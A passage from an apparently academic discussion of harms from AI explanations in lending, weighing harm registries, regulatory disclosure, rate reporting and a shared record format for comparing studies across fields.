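A registry within one company avoids some of these problems because nobody outside has to see it. But a lawyer might still advise against keeping a written list of known faults, and other companies would learn nothing from the registry. If companies shared a registry, each would benefit from the others' reports but bear the burden of its own, so most would probably wait for others to start. Researchers are the most likely to contribute first because they already publish their results, and a journal could ask for a completed record with each paper.

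Martens and colleagues favour legal proposals that would make developers tell regulators about the risks of their explanations in advance. A legal duty would deal with the lack of incentive, but it would work better for documented harms than for unforeseen ones. Developers would also have an incentive to list every conceivable risk, as the makers of some medicines do, to avoid being accused of leaving one out. A regulator could ask for test results on a few specified harms instead.

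Every entry in a registry needs the number of cases checked as well as the number of harms found. Without both, even honest reports could make a bank that looks harder for problems seem more dangerous. Suppose one bank finds 12 harmful explanations among 10,000 checked, and another finds two among 200. The first bank reports more harms, but its rate is 0.12%, compared with 1% at the second.

Even with that information, a registry would share the main weakness of existing incident records. It could collect faults people can see, such as a reversed sign, but it could not measure overreliance.

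### One format, several theories

A serious objection to any unified account is that some of these harms have almost nothing in common. Overreliance happens when an officer forms a belief about the model and acts on it. Membership inference works because a model treats the records it was trained on differently from other records, and an attacker's software can exploit this even if no human reads the explanation. Neither a theory of how people form beliefs nor a theory of how models treat their training records will predict both when officers defer and which records leak.

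This is a good argument against a single theory, but a weaker one against studying the harms together. The bank chooses one explanation, and that choice affects all the harms. If it rounds its scores to protect its customers' data, officers may find them easier to read, or may find them too vague to reveal a mistake. The bank can't weigh the two effects if one appears only in security papers and the other only in papers on human behaviour. Similarly, a drug may cause both a rash and an addiction, and doctors need to know about both even though they have different causes.

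Theories that explain only some of the harms are also possible. One might well cover overreliance, misreading and false lessons, which all depend on what people conclude from an explanation. Another might cover membership inference and the copying of models, which both depend on what outsiders can learn from a model's outputs.

The common format would still need separate lists of harms for different uses. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and Carvalho, 2026) assesses the feedback that AI systems give to language learners. Its six criteria include whether the feedback identifies the cause of an error, whether it puts the most important error first, and whether it helps learners to regulate their own learning. That last criterion doesn't apply to a loan applicant, who may need to know an income threshold instead. Studies of both uses could have the same rows for comparison,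 frequency and severity, and fill them in for different harms.

A security researcher would leave the interpretation row empty, or write "not applicable", and would put the attacker's success rate under frequency. This is a small drawback. A bigger risk is that people in different fields would understand the rows differently, making the records look comparable when they weren't.

Researchers can test for this before anyone builds a registry. Two people from different fields could independently fill in records for the same 30 papers and compare the results. Abedin and an assistant did something similar when they separately screened articles for the 2021 review. They reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.7, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two people filling in records agreed about the comparison in each paper but not about who was harmed, the row for people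 affected would need clearer instructions.
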